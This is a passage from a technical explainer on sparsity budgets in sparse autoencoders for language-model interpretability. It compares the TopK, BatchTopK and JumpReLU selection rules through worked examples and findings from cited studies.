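# Fixed and adaptive sparsity budgets in sparse autoencoders, and what they assume about concepts per token

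## What is a sparsity budget?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can read. It rewrites each internal state of the model as a sum of a few directions from a learned set that may hold thousands or millions. The sparsity budget is the limit or penalty that controls how many directions the SAE uses during training. Each way of setting this budget assumes something about how much a language model represents at any one point in a text.

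### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds one list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model common in early SAE experiments, and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M. The model's components communicate by reading this vector and adding their results to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that nothing in the residual stream singles out the individual entries. So there is little reason to expect any single entry to stand for something on its own.

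A direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the entries of the activation vector, is a better candidate for representing a concept. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. A concept here is a reusable piece of information that the model represents, and some concepts may have no human name. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to the old result that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen".

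Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, offer an example that is worth keeping in mind throughout. At the token "Canada", the activation vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun":

x ≈ b + a₁·(country) + a₂·(North America) + a₃·(starts with C) + a₄·(noun)

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant offset, and a₁ to a₄ are the strengths. A real token presumably involves more than four concepts. The choice of budget depends on how many more, and on whether the number differs much between "Canada" and a comma.

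The hypothesis has decent support and known exceptions. One piece of evidence Barez and colleagues cite is that adding a single direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour in a targeted way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which days and months lay on circles in two-dimensional planes, which no single direction can capture, though the interpretation of those circles is still disputed. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

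### More concepts than dimensions

A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model surely represents more than 512 concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit in the extra concepts by using directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in a network small enough to draw. They trained it to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

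The pentagon arrangement causes interference between concepts. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.31. If one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction shows 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. A cutoff can remove a false reading of that size. But if two concepts are present and a third lies between them, the false reading on the third doubles to 0.62, and a cutoff high enough to remove it will also remove many true readings. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

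A high-dimensional space can hold far more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions only need to be *almost* at right angles, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A theorem from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering long, mostly empty lists from short ones, also applies here. As Shi and colleagues explain, if k out of n possible concepts are present, a suitable encoding needs on the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions. With a million possible concepts and 50 present at a time, that is about 500, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. The requirement depends mostly on the number of concepts present on a token and very little on the total number. However, an SAE is much cruder than the solvers in the theorem, so the guarantee does not carry over to it.

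Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models. It would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons appear even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to run the sum in reverse: given only x, find the directions and their strengths. It has two halves. The encoder computes a score for each of its learned units, the latents, and the decoder adds up the directions of the latents whose scores are above zero:

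a = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Da + b

E is the encoder's matrix, and b and c are learned offsets. The function σ sets most scores to zero, and the choice of σ is where many of the methods differ. The vector a holds the resulting scores, one per latent. Each column of the decoder's matrix D is one latent's direction, usually fixed at length 1, and D as a whole is the dictionary. The number of columns is the width, and it normally exceeds the number of entries in x, often many times over. The output x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the reconstruction error small, where the error is the squared distance between the original and the copy:

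error = ‖x − x̂‖²

If the SAE had learned ideal latents, it would answer "Canada" with four positive scores and zeros everywhere else.

Researchers usually describe the result with two numbers, L0 and explained variance. L0 is the number of latents with non-zero scores on a token, or the average of that number over many tokens. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the average error from always guessing the mean activation vector, so it is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for the constant guess.

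Neither number measures whether the latents match the model's concepts. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues, who built artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with one latent per direction. When all the directions were used equally often, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among the latents. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting, so the data contained enough information to find them. The artificial data had none of the correlations of real text, so this ranking of methods may well not transfer.

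### Why the number of active latents needs a limit

Without a limit on L0, an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly using a useless dictionary. Suppose an activation vector has 512 entries and the SAE has 1,024 latents, two for each entry, with one equal to the entry's positive part and the other to its negative part. On a typical token, 512 latents are active and the error is exactly zero, but the dictionary contains only the entries the researcher started with. Rotating all the axes by any angle gives another dictionary that reconstructs perfectly and is equally useless. Researchers can't use reconstruction error to distinguish these dictionaries from one that contains a "country" direction.

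The SAE has more unknowns than equations, so many different sets of scores produce the same x̂. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards Monosemanticity* that recovering a long vector from a shorter one is possible only because the long one is mostly zeros. The sparsity budget imposes this condition on the scores.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested what happens without a sparsity penalty. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob", and ran the model again on a variant with "Vanessa" in Bob's place. Then they swapped latent scores from the second run into the first, one at a time, and measured how quickly the predictions moved towards those of the variant. They needed fewer swaps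 with a sparse dictionary than with principal components, a standard way of decomposing data. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty lost this advantage. However, the dictionaries with the strongest penalty reconstructed the activations less accurately and never brought the predictions as close to those of the variant.

A separate reason to limit the number of active latents is that people have to be able to use the explanation. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a dictionary could match concepts one to one and still activate thousands of latents on a single input, and nobody could use an explanation with a thousand terms. The two reasons can lead to different budgets. If a token really involves 200 concepts, a budget of 20 gives an explanation that is easy to read but decomposes the token incorrectly.

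### A count, an average or a price

The simplest limit, used by TopK, is a fixed number of latents per token. The researcher picks a number k, say 32, and the SAE keeps the 32 highest-scoring latents on every token, whether the token is "Canada" or a comma.

A looser budget sets only the average number of active latents per token. The researcher still picks k, but it limits the total across a large batch of tokens, so "Canada" might use 45 latents while a comma uses 10. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced this method, BatchTopK, in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) because they doubted that all activation vectors contain the same number of parts.

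With a price, the researcher sets no count at all. Training minimises the error plus a charge λ for each active latent:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of active latents)

Under this loss, activating a latent on a token is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error by more than λ, so the number of active latents depends on the data. JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own cutoff, uses a penalty of this kind. The L0 that a given penalty will produce is hard to predict. To get JumpReLU SAEs with roughly 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues used penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

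The early SAEs of 2023, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues, also used a penalty, but they penalized the sum of the scores (the L1 norm) instead of the number of active latents. They could train on the sum because it changes smoothly, whereas a count changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow. The drawback is that an L1 penalty depends on how strongly a latent is active as well as whether it is active, so the scores come out too small.

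Every form of sparsity budget requires someone to choose a number, and researchers disagree about whether a correct one exists. Cunningham and colleagues varied their sparsity penalty and plotted the average number of active latents against the unexplained variance. The curve was smooth, with no bend to suggest a natural stopping point, which they took as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse description. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a correct L0 exists but that such plots cannot reveal it. Their argument starts from artificial data, where they know which concepts are present in each sample.

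### Latents are not concepts

An L0 of 50 means that about 50 concepts are active in the model per token only if each latent stands for one concept and each concept has one latent. Zhang and Wang describe this one-to-one match as the ideal, but real SAEs don't fully meet either condition. Much of the literature makes it easier to confuse latents with concepts by using "feature" for both the learned unit and the thing it is supposed to track. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by reserving "latent" for the learned unit.

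One concept can be split across several latents. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fired on apostrophes, mostly those before an "s". It missed others because two more latents covered the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". A concept whose values lie on a circle, as the days of the week may, could also need several latents to represent the circle.

One latent can also represent several concepts. Every country name is a noun, so training pushes an SAE with too few latents toward including some of the "noun" direction in its "country" direction. In the extreme case, a single latent that fires only on "Canada" could represent all four concepts in the example, giving the token an L0 of 1 with nothing missing from the reconstruction. Splitting and absorption, in which specific latents replace general ones or keep them from firing, are systematic versions of these mismatches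 between latents and concepts.

The count also treats all active latents as equal, although some contribute much more than others. Across the hundreds of SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. The latents that contributed most also tended to be harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another, so the assumption of one latent per concept is least safe for them.

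An SAE's width, or number of latents, is misleading in the same way. One SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fire. Shi and colleagues note that the Gemma Scope team, which released a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns against treating 30 million latents as 30 million features.

Researchers can compare the number of active latents with the true number of concepts only in artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for example, build a dataset from five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so the true average is two per sample. No such figure exists for "Canada" in a real model. If an SAE uses more latents on "Canada" than on a comma, it may be responding to extra concepts, or its dictionary may only divide country names more finely than punctuation.

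## What does each selection rule assume about a token?

An SAE's encoder gives every latent a score on every token, and a selection rule then sets most of those scores to zero. TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK all entered language-model research in 2024, and researchers still use all three in 2026. These rules can keep different latents from the same scores because each assumes something different about what a token contains.

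A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose an SAE has only four latents, and its encoder gives two tokens these scores:

token A: 5.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2

token B: 3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 2.2

Token A has one strong score and three weak ones, while token B has four of similar size. The researcher wants two active latents per token, so k = 2. Below, sᵢ is the raw score of latent i and aᵢ is its score after selection.

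### TopK: the same count on every token

TopK keeps the k highest scores on each token:

aᵢ = sᵢ if sᵢ is among the token's k highest scores, otherwise aᵢ = 0

On token A it keeps the scores 5.0 and 0.6. On token B it keeps 3.0 and 2.8 but discards 2.5, which is higher than the 0.6 it kept on A.

Makhzani and Frey published the TopK rule in 2013. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-2 Small and GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), with up to 16 million latents. They wanted to set L0 directly and to avoid the shrunken scores that an L1 penalty produces. To check for shrinkage, they froze the dictionary and the choice of active latents in trained SAEs, then searched for scores that reconstructed the activations better. These better scores were higher on average in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs.

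Using exactly k latents on every token assumes that "Canada" and a comma need the same number. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and said they would rather constrain the average number per token.

k is often an upper limit on the number of active latents. The code that Gao and colleagues used sets any negative scores to zero after the selection, so a token with a single positive score would have one active latent even at k = 2. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines TopK in the same way. But Gao and colleagues found that the k highest scores are almost always positive for reasonable values of k, so in practice nearly every token has exactly k active latents.

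During training, TopK also updates only the selected latents, because only they contribute to the reconstruction. A latent that stops reaching the top k therefore stops learning and may never become active again. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures.

Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss. For each token, training computes the leftover error e = x − x̂. It takes the dead latents with the highest scores on that token, typically 512 of them, and uses those alone to build a reconstruction ê of the leftover error. The full loss is then

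loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. The dead latents learn to represent what the active ones missed, until some of them score highly enough to make the top k. Gao and colleagues also started each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE, and the auxiliary loss added about 10% to the computing cost.

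Researchers still use this recipe. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a TopK-style selection with an auxiliary loss of this kind for GPT-2 and Mistral, and Zhang and colleagues used TopK SAEs in their 2026 experiments.

### JumpReLU: a threshold for each latent

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, started from a different problem. Because of interference between directions, a latent's raw score is often a little above zero when its concept is absent. The older ReLU rule keeps every positive score, so it keeps these false readings too. Training can remove them by lowering the latent's offset, but that lowers its true scores by the same amount. JumpReLU separates the decision about whether a latent is active from the measurement of how strongly:

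aᵢ = sᵢ if sᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise aᵢ = 0

Each latent has its own threshold θᵢ, and a score above the threshold passes through unchanged.

JumpReLU assumes that each latent has its own proper threshold and that training can find it. Suppose the thresholds in the example are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1. On token A, JumpReLU keeps the first latent's 5.0 and the fourth's 0.2 but drops the 0.6 and the 0.4. On token B, it keeps all four. These thresholds would make sense if the first three latents have close neighbours in the dictionary, so that their scores below 1 are mostly interference, while the fourth has none, so that even a score of 0.2 is real signal. If the fourth latent's threshold is wrong, keeping its 0.2 adds noise.

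Finding it takes some care. JumpReLU trains on reconstruction error plus a price λ for each active latent, and on any single token this loss stays flat in θᵢ until the threshold passes the token's score, where it jumps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the *average* loss over many tokens is smooth, because a small rise in the threshold switches the latent off on a few tokens out of many. They derived its slope, which in words is

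slope = (error saved at the threshold − λ) × (density of scores at the threshold)

The first term is the average amount by which latent i reduces the squared error on tokens where its score is right at θᵢ. Training lowers the threshold if this reduction is greater than λ and raises it if the reduction is smaller, so the threshold settles where the reduction equals λ.

To estimate this slope from a batch, they used a straight-through estimator, which computes the reconstruction with the real jump but uses an artificial slope to calculate parameter updates. For the count of active latents, the artificial slope with respect to θᵢ is −1/ε if the score lies within ε/2 of the threshold, and zero otherwise. A very small ε leaves few tokens in the window and makes the estimate noisy, whereas a large ε biases it. They found that 0.001 worked well after scaling the activations to a standard size. The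 penalty weight λ affects only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder learn only from reconstruction error, as in TopK, and no auxiliary loss is necessary.

If all directions had length 1 and were exactly at right angles, and if the scores were accurate, a latent with score s would reduce squared error by s². By the slope formula, every threshold would then settle at the square root of λ. Separate thresholds are therefore useful only because real directions overlap and real scores are imperfect. The formula also implies that training adjusts a latent's threshold only on tokens where the latent's score is close to it. A rare latent has few such tokens, so its threshold is likely to be among the least certain in the dictionary.

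In the example, JumpReLU keeps six scores, an average of three per token, although the researcher wanted two. Bussmann and colleagues count this as a major drawback, because reaching a chosen L0 takes repeated training runs at different prices. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had in fact trained a version that aims at a target, by replacing the penalty with

λ·(L0/target − 1)²

As written, the penalty applies to each token separately. It is λ for a token with twice the target number of active latents and zero for a token with exactly the target number. It therefore pushes individual tokens towards the same count, which brings back some of TopK's assumption.

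### BatchTopK: one cutoff for everything

BatchTopK, which came out in December 2024, applies TopK's idea to a whole training batch. It pools the scores of all n tokens and keeps the n × k highest. In the example, these are the four highest of eight scores (5.0, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.5), so token A keeps one latent and token B keeps three.

Real batches are much larger. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens, so with 12,288 latents and k = 32, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of about 50 million scores. They used the same auxiliary loss as TopK to revive dead latents.

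Because of the pooling, a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch. Suppose token A shares a batch with a token C whose scores are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The four highest scores are now 5.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so token A keeps three latents instead of one, even though its own scores haven't changed.

That is tolerable during training but not when somebody wants to use the SAE to explain a token. So after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the pooling with a fixed threshold:

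θ = the average, over many batches, of the lowest score kept in each batch

From then on, a latent is active if its score exceeds θ, regardless of the other tokens. In the example, the lowest score kept was 2.5 in the first batch and 0.4 in the second, so θ is their average, 1.45. Token A then has one active latent, token B has four and token C has none, for an average of about 1.7 rather than 2. The cutoff would vary far less with thousands of tokens per batch, but k would still describe only the average number of active latents per token on text similar to that used to estimate θ.

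BatchTopK assumes that scores are comparable across tokens and latents, so that a score of 2.5 means more than a score of 0.6 wherever the two occur. This may not hold, because doubling the length of an activation vector roughly doubles all of its scores. BatchTopK therefore gives longer vectors more latents, whether or not they involve more concepts. JumpReLU has the same weakness. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem in their TopK work by scaling every activation vector to length 1 before encoding it.

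Comparing scores between latents is also difficult. A latent in a BatchTopK SAE can have its own offset, so training can make it harder to activate, for example by lowering all its scores by 0.5. But then the latent also contributes 0.5 too little whenever it is active. ReLU SAEs have the same problem, which JumpReLU solves by giving each latent a separate threshold.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, includes BatchTopK SAEs with Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss. Korznikov and colleagues also tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU on artificial data, another sign that both remain standard choices.

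### Which threshold, and whose price?

Gao and colleagues point out that TopK is equivalent to JumpReLU with a threshold chosen afresh for each token, so that exactly k latents pass it. This gives a compact way to compare the rules on the example:

| Rule | Active on A | Active on B | Where the cutoff lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2 | 2 | between 0.4 and 0.6 on A, between 2.5 and 2.8 on B |
| BatchTopK, in training | 1 | 3 | between 2.2 and 2.5 on both tokens |
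| JumpReLU | 2 | 4 | at 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, depending on the latent |

TopK's cutoff belongs to the token and JumpReLU's to the latent, while BatchTopK uses the same one everywhere.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) arrives at a similar comparison from the theory of constrained optimisation. In that theory, a limit on a quantity can be replaced by a penalty on it, weighted by a number called a Lagrange multiplier. With the right multiplier, minimising the loss plus the penalty leads to the same solution as minimising the loss under the limit. TopK sets a separate limit for each token, so each token has its own multiplier, whereas BatchTopK sets one limit for the whole batch, so all the tokens share one.

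Assume again that the directions have length 1 and lie at right angles, so that keeping a latent with score s reduces squared error by s². If each latent kept adds a fixed penalty, a latent is worth keeping when s² exceeds that penalty. Keeping two latents on token A requires a penalty between 0.16 and 0.36, the squares of 0.4 and 0.6. Keeping two on token B requires a penalty between 6.25 and 7.84. TopK therefore in effect applies a penalty at least 17 times as large to a latent on B as to one on A. A shared penalty between 4.84 and 6.25 gives BatchTopK's result, one latent on A and three on B.

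Both rules use four latents in total, but TopK's unequal cutoffs lead to a larger error. TopK leaves a squared error of 0.20 on A and 11.09 on B, for a total of 11.29. BatchTopK leaves 0.56 on A and 4.84 on B, for a total of 5.40. In this idealised setting, no other choice of four scores would leave less total error than BatchTopK's.

JumpReLU also applies the same penalty per active latent to every token, but the researcher sets that penalty in advance and L0 depends on it. BatchTopK is closely related, except that the researcher sets the average L0, which determines an implicit penalty. The analogy is less exact for real SAEs because their encoders rank latents by score rather than by how much error each would remove, and the two rankings can differ when directions overlap.

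Lubana and colleagues read each rule as a prior, meaning an expectation set before seeing any data. Under TopK's prior, every token has exactly k active latents. Under BatchTopK's, the count varies around a mean of k, and under JumpReLU's, it varies around no particular mean. All three priors also assume that the count at each position is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the fifth token and the five-hundredth should need the same number of latents on average. Finally, they assume that once the count is fixed, every set of latents of that size is equally likely.

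The last assumption is false for language, since "country" and "noun" should appear together far more often than "country" and "verb". None of the selection rules can represent this difference, even if the count varies from token to token.

### The region in which a latent is active

The rules also differ in which activation vectors can switch a given latent on. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the shape of the region these vectors occupy for TopK and JumpReLU. They argue that an SAE can dedicate a latent to a concept only if this region has the right shape for that concept.

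For JumpReLU the region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary:

latent i is active where wᵢ·x + cᵢ > θᵢ

Here wᵢ is the latent's encoder direction and cᵢ is its offset, which includes the constant offset b. The boundary does not depend on other latents. A JumpReLU latent can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary can separate the activation vectors that contain the concept from those that don't. If a concept occupies a middle range along some direction, with other concepts on either side, one flat boundary can't isolate it.

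For TopK, the region where a latent is active depends on comparisons between latents. With four latents and k = 2, the first two are active together when each scores higher than both the third and the fourth, which requires four comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' version, which has no encoder offsets, each comparison defines a flat boundary, and all four boundaries pass through one point. They enclose an infinite pyramid with its tip at that point. Hindupur and colleagues call the higher-dimensional version a hyperpyramid. The first latent can also be active with the third or with the fourth, so its full region is a union of three pyramids.

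A pyramid of this kind widens steadily from its tip, so whether an activation vector lies inside depends only on the vector's direction from the tip. If all the scores on token A were ten times smaller, TopK would still keep the first two latents. JumpReLU would drop both latents it had kept, because their scores would be 0.5 and 0.02. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that TopK assumes concepts are separable by angle.

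They also conclude that TopK assumes every concept has the same dimensionality, meaning the number of independent directions needed to describe it. Some concepts may need only one direction, while the days of the week may need two. TopK uses k latents for each. JumpReLU can use more latents for concepts with more dimensions, and in Hindupur and colleagues' experiments it did, while TopK did not.

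Unlike the "Canada" example, the analysis by Hindupur and colleagues assumes that concepts are mutually exclusive clusters, so each activation vector belongs to exactly one. Under that assumption, a token needs more latents when its concept is more complex. If concepts are instead directions that add up, a token needs more latents when more concepts are present. Either would justify letting the number of latents vary, but a high count on a token doesn't reveal which applies.

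One drawback of TopK's comparisons is that a latent with a positive score can stay inactive because other latents have higher scores. Zhang and colleagues call this *rank interference*. It affects the third and fourth latents on token B, which score 2.5 and 2.2. Zhang and colleagues also note that if a concept can be identified only by several latents firing together, TopK can't represent it when that number exceeds k, however large the dictionary is.

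Hindupur and colleagues did not analyse BatchTopK, but after training it is JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent, so its regions are also half-spaces. During training, the boundary shifts with the contents of each batch.

### Which rule reconstructs best?

Bussmann and colleagues compared the rules on activations from the middle layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, training each SAE on a billion tokens. They measured reconstruction error and cross-entropy degradation, which is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Cross-entropy degradation is arguably more important, because a small reconstruction error in the wrong direction can make the model's predictions much worse.

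On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK largely beat TopK on both reconstruction error and damage to the model's predictions across dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents at k = 32. With 12,288 latents, it also beat both TopK and JumpReLU at k = 16, 32 and 64. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, BatchTopK again beat TopK. It had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k and did less damage to the model's predictions at k = 16, but JumpReLU did less damage at k = 32 and 64.

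Rajamanoharan and colleagues had earlier compared JumpReLU with TopK on the larger Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens. At equal average L0, JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions at least as well as TopK and often slightly better. Five people also judged whether individual latents had a single clear meaning, and their ratings were similar for both rules. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability.

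Rules that let the number of active latents vary between tokens reconstruct at least as well as TopK, but this is weak evidence that tokens contain different numbers of concepts. Any selection that TopK permits also meets BatchTopK's limit, because k on every token is also k on average. The best error achievable under BatchTopK can therefore never be higher than under TopK, whatever the data look like. For example, tokens A and B might both involve four concepts, three of them faint on A. With k = 2, BatchTopK would still give A one latent and B three, and it would reconstruct the pair better than TopK.

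An experiment by Gao and colleagues also suggests that a variable count does not help much by itself. They took SAEs trained with TopK and replaced the rule with a single fixed threshold, which lets the count vary between tokens. The reconstruction error was no better than with TopK at the same average L0, and it was worse above the L0 used in training. BatchTopK's advantage may therefore come mostly from the dictionary it learns when the count varies during training. It may also come partly from differences in the length of activation vectors, which the experiment had removed by scaling every vector to length 1.

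## Does the number of active concepts vary between tokens?

A comma and the word "Canada" probably don't involve exactly the same number of concepts, and the OpenAI team that brought TopK to language models also doubted that they would. The difference is hard to measure. Researchers have counted active latents, compared reconstruction errors and estimated how many dimensions groups of activation vectors occupy, but all of these can vary even when the number of concepts stays the same. There is good evidence that some tokens need more latents than others, but much less evidence that they contain more concepts.

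### How many latents BatchTopK uses

Bussmann and colleagues plotted the number of active latents per token for one of their BatchTopK SAEs. Some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. A separate peak at the low end came from the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the first word of a text. They argue that this marker contains little information, so BatchTopK uses few latents for it, whereas TopK would use the usual k.

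The marker is unusual, though, because nothing comes before it, so the model computes the same activation vector for it in every text. A single latent pointing in the direction of that vector can reproduce it almost perfectly, however many concepts the vector contains. Using fewer latents there is useful, but we can't infer from the low count that the vector contains few concepts.

The upper end of the distribution is also hard to interpret, because some spread would arise by chance. If every token had the same number of concepts, and each latent independently passed the shared cutoff with a fixed probability, the number of active latents would have a standard deviation of at most √k. At k = 32 that is less than 6, so a count above 80 would practically never occur. At k = 64 it is 8, and about 2% of tokens could exceed 80 by chance. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with both values but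 do not state which one produced the distribution.

If tokens differ a lot in how many latents they need, letting the number vary should reduce the error. Lubana and colleagues tested this on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B by training TopK SAEs, which use the same number of latents on every token, and BatchTopK SAEs, which let the number vary. They measured the error as a share of the size of the activations. It was 0.155 with TopK and 0.152 with BatchTopK on stories, 0.144 and 0.139 on web text, and 0.154 and 0.149 on code. These reductions of 2% to 3.5% don't give much support to the idea that equal counts are a serious handicap. They are still compatible with large differences between tokens, because the last few latents on a token usually contribute little, so moving them to other tokens changes the error little.

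### Clusters with known dimensions

Hindupur and colleagues built artificial data in which some points need more latents than others. The data had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each representing one concept. The clusters had intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126, meaning that the points in each cluster varied along that many independent directions. Each cluster spread evenly over its directions, and all five had similar total variance.

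TopK SAEs used the same number of latents on every cluster, so their error rose with the cluster's dimension. They explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension, which took a k of about 8 for the smallest cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters and explained at least 80% of the variance of nearly every cluster across the sparsity settings.

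In a simplified case where the same k directions had to serve every point in an evenly spread cluster of dimension d, they would explain a fraction k/d of its variance. With k = 32, they would explain all the variance of the three smaller clusters, about half that of the 62-dimensional cluster, and a quarter that of the largest. Raising k to 126 would explain all the variance in every cluster, but would allow 21 times as many latents as the smallest cluster has dimensions.

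Every point contains exactly one concept, yet the number of latents it needs ranges from about 6 to 126. This is a strong argument against reading the number of active latents as the number of concepts and, if real concepts differ this much in dimension, an equally strong argument against using a fixed number of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues chose these dimensions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether real concepts differ in this way. For a test closer to natural language, they trained small two-layer language models on 128-token strings from an artificial grammar with English subject-verb-object order. The models' activations formed clusters by part of speech, and the number of dimensions that held 99% of a cluster's variance differed between parts of speech. The value of k that TopK needed to bring the error below 5% of the variance also differed between them.

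The values of k are better evidence than the number of dimensions each part of speech occupies. A part of speech could occupy many dimensions because it contains many words, each with its own direction. A large enough dictionary could then use one latent per word, and no token would need more than one. The error at a given k depends on how well the SAE reconstructs individual tokens, so it is more direct evidence of how many latents a token needs. A two-layer model of an artificial grammar is very different from Gemma, but a model of real text would probably have at least as much variety.

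Letting the number of active latents vary did not solve every problem, even on artificial data. In another experiment, Hindupur and colleagues placed clusters of points on a plane, at different distances from the origin. They measured how well individual latents picked out each cluster using F1, which reaches 1 when a latent fires on all of a cluster's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a cluster that a straight line could isolate, but never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster that no line could. TopK latents scored rather poorly on both.

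### Do concepts accumulate over a text?

A language model computes each activation vector from the current token and everything before it. The 500th token of a text might therefore involve more concepts than the fifth. Lubana and colleagues looked for such growth in Gemma 2 2B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each position, they collected activation vectors from many different texts, scaled them to length 1 and estimated their intrinsic dimension:

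intrinsic dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine between vectors from different texts)

If the vectors all point the same way, the average squared cosine is 1 and the dimension is 1. If they are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, the average is 0.01 and the dimension is 100.

The intrinsic dimension rose steadily with position in both models. It stayed nearly constant when Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text, so the growth depends on position. They conclude that activations become "denser" over a text and that the number of concepts needed to explain them varies with context.

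But the formula for intrinsic dimension measures how much activations vary across different texts at the same position, and this can change while the number of concepts on each token stays the same. Suppose every token contains exactly one concept, and each concept has its own direction at right angles to the others. If the concept is one of 10 equally likely possibilities at position 5 and one of 100 at position 500, the intrinsic dimension rises from 10 to 100, though every token still has one concept.

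The intrinsic dimension can even fall when the number of concepts per token rises. Suppose the pool stays at 100 concepts while the number active on each token rises from 1 to 10, all equally strong. Tokens from two different texts then share one concept on average, and the average squared cosine rises from 0.010 to about 0.018, so the intrinsic dimension falls from 100 to 55.

Some of the growth in real models probably occurs because the openings of texts resemble one another more than their middles do. Other evidence suggests that later activations depend heavily on context. Lubana and colleagues found that combinations of the 500 preceding activation vectors could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Five hundred unrelated vectors would span about 22% of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, so not all of the explained variance reflects shared content. A token with so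 much context behind it plausibly involves more concepts, but a model can also drop old information as it takes in new information, so the number need not grow.

### Can an SAE use more latents late in a text?

Lubana and colleagues argue that SAEs are badly suited to such growth because their priors treat every position alike, an assumption they call "time-invariant sparsity". They base this argument on the training objective, which adds up error and sparsity penalties token by token.

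TopK fixes the number of active latents per token, while JumpReLU and BatchTopK let it vary with the data. Suppose an early token has 20 concepts and a late token has 60. Each concept has its own latent with a score of 2, and the latents' directions are orthogonal, so using a latent reduces the squared error by 4. If JumpReLU's sparsity penalty is 1 per active latent, its loss is lowest with 20 latents on the early token and 60 on the late one, even though the penalty is the same for both. BatchTopK can reach the same result with k = 40 if the batch has equal numbers of early and late tokens. TopK with k = 40 would have 20 latents to spare on the early token and 20 too few on the late one.

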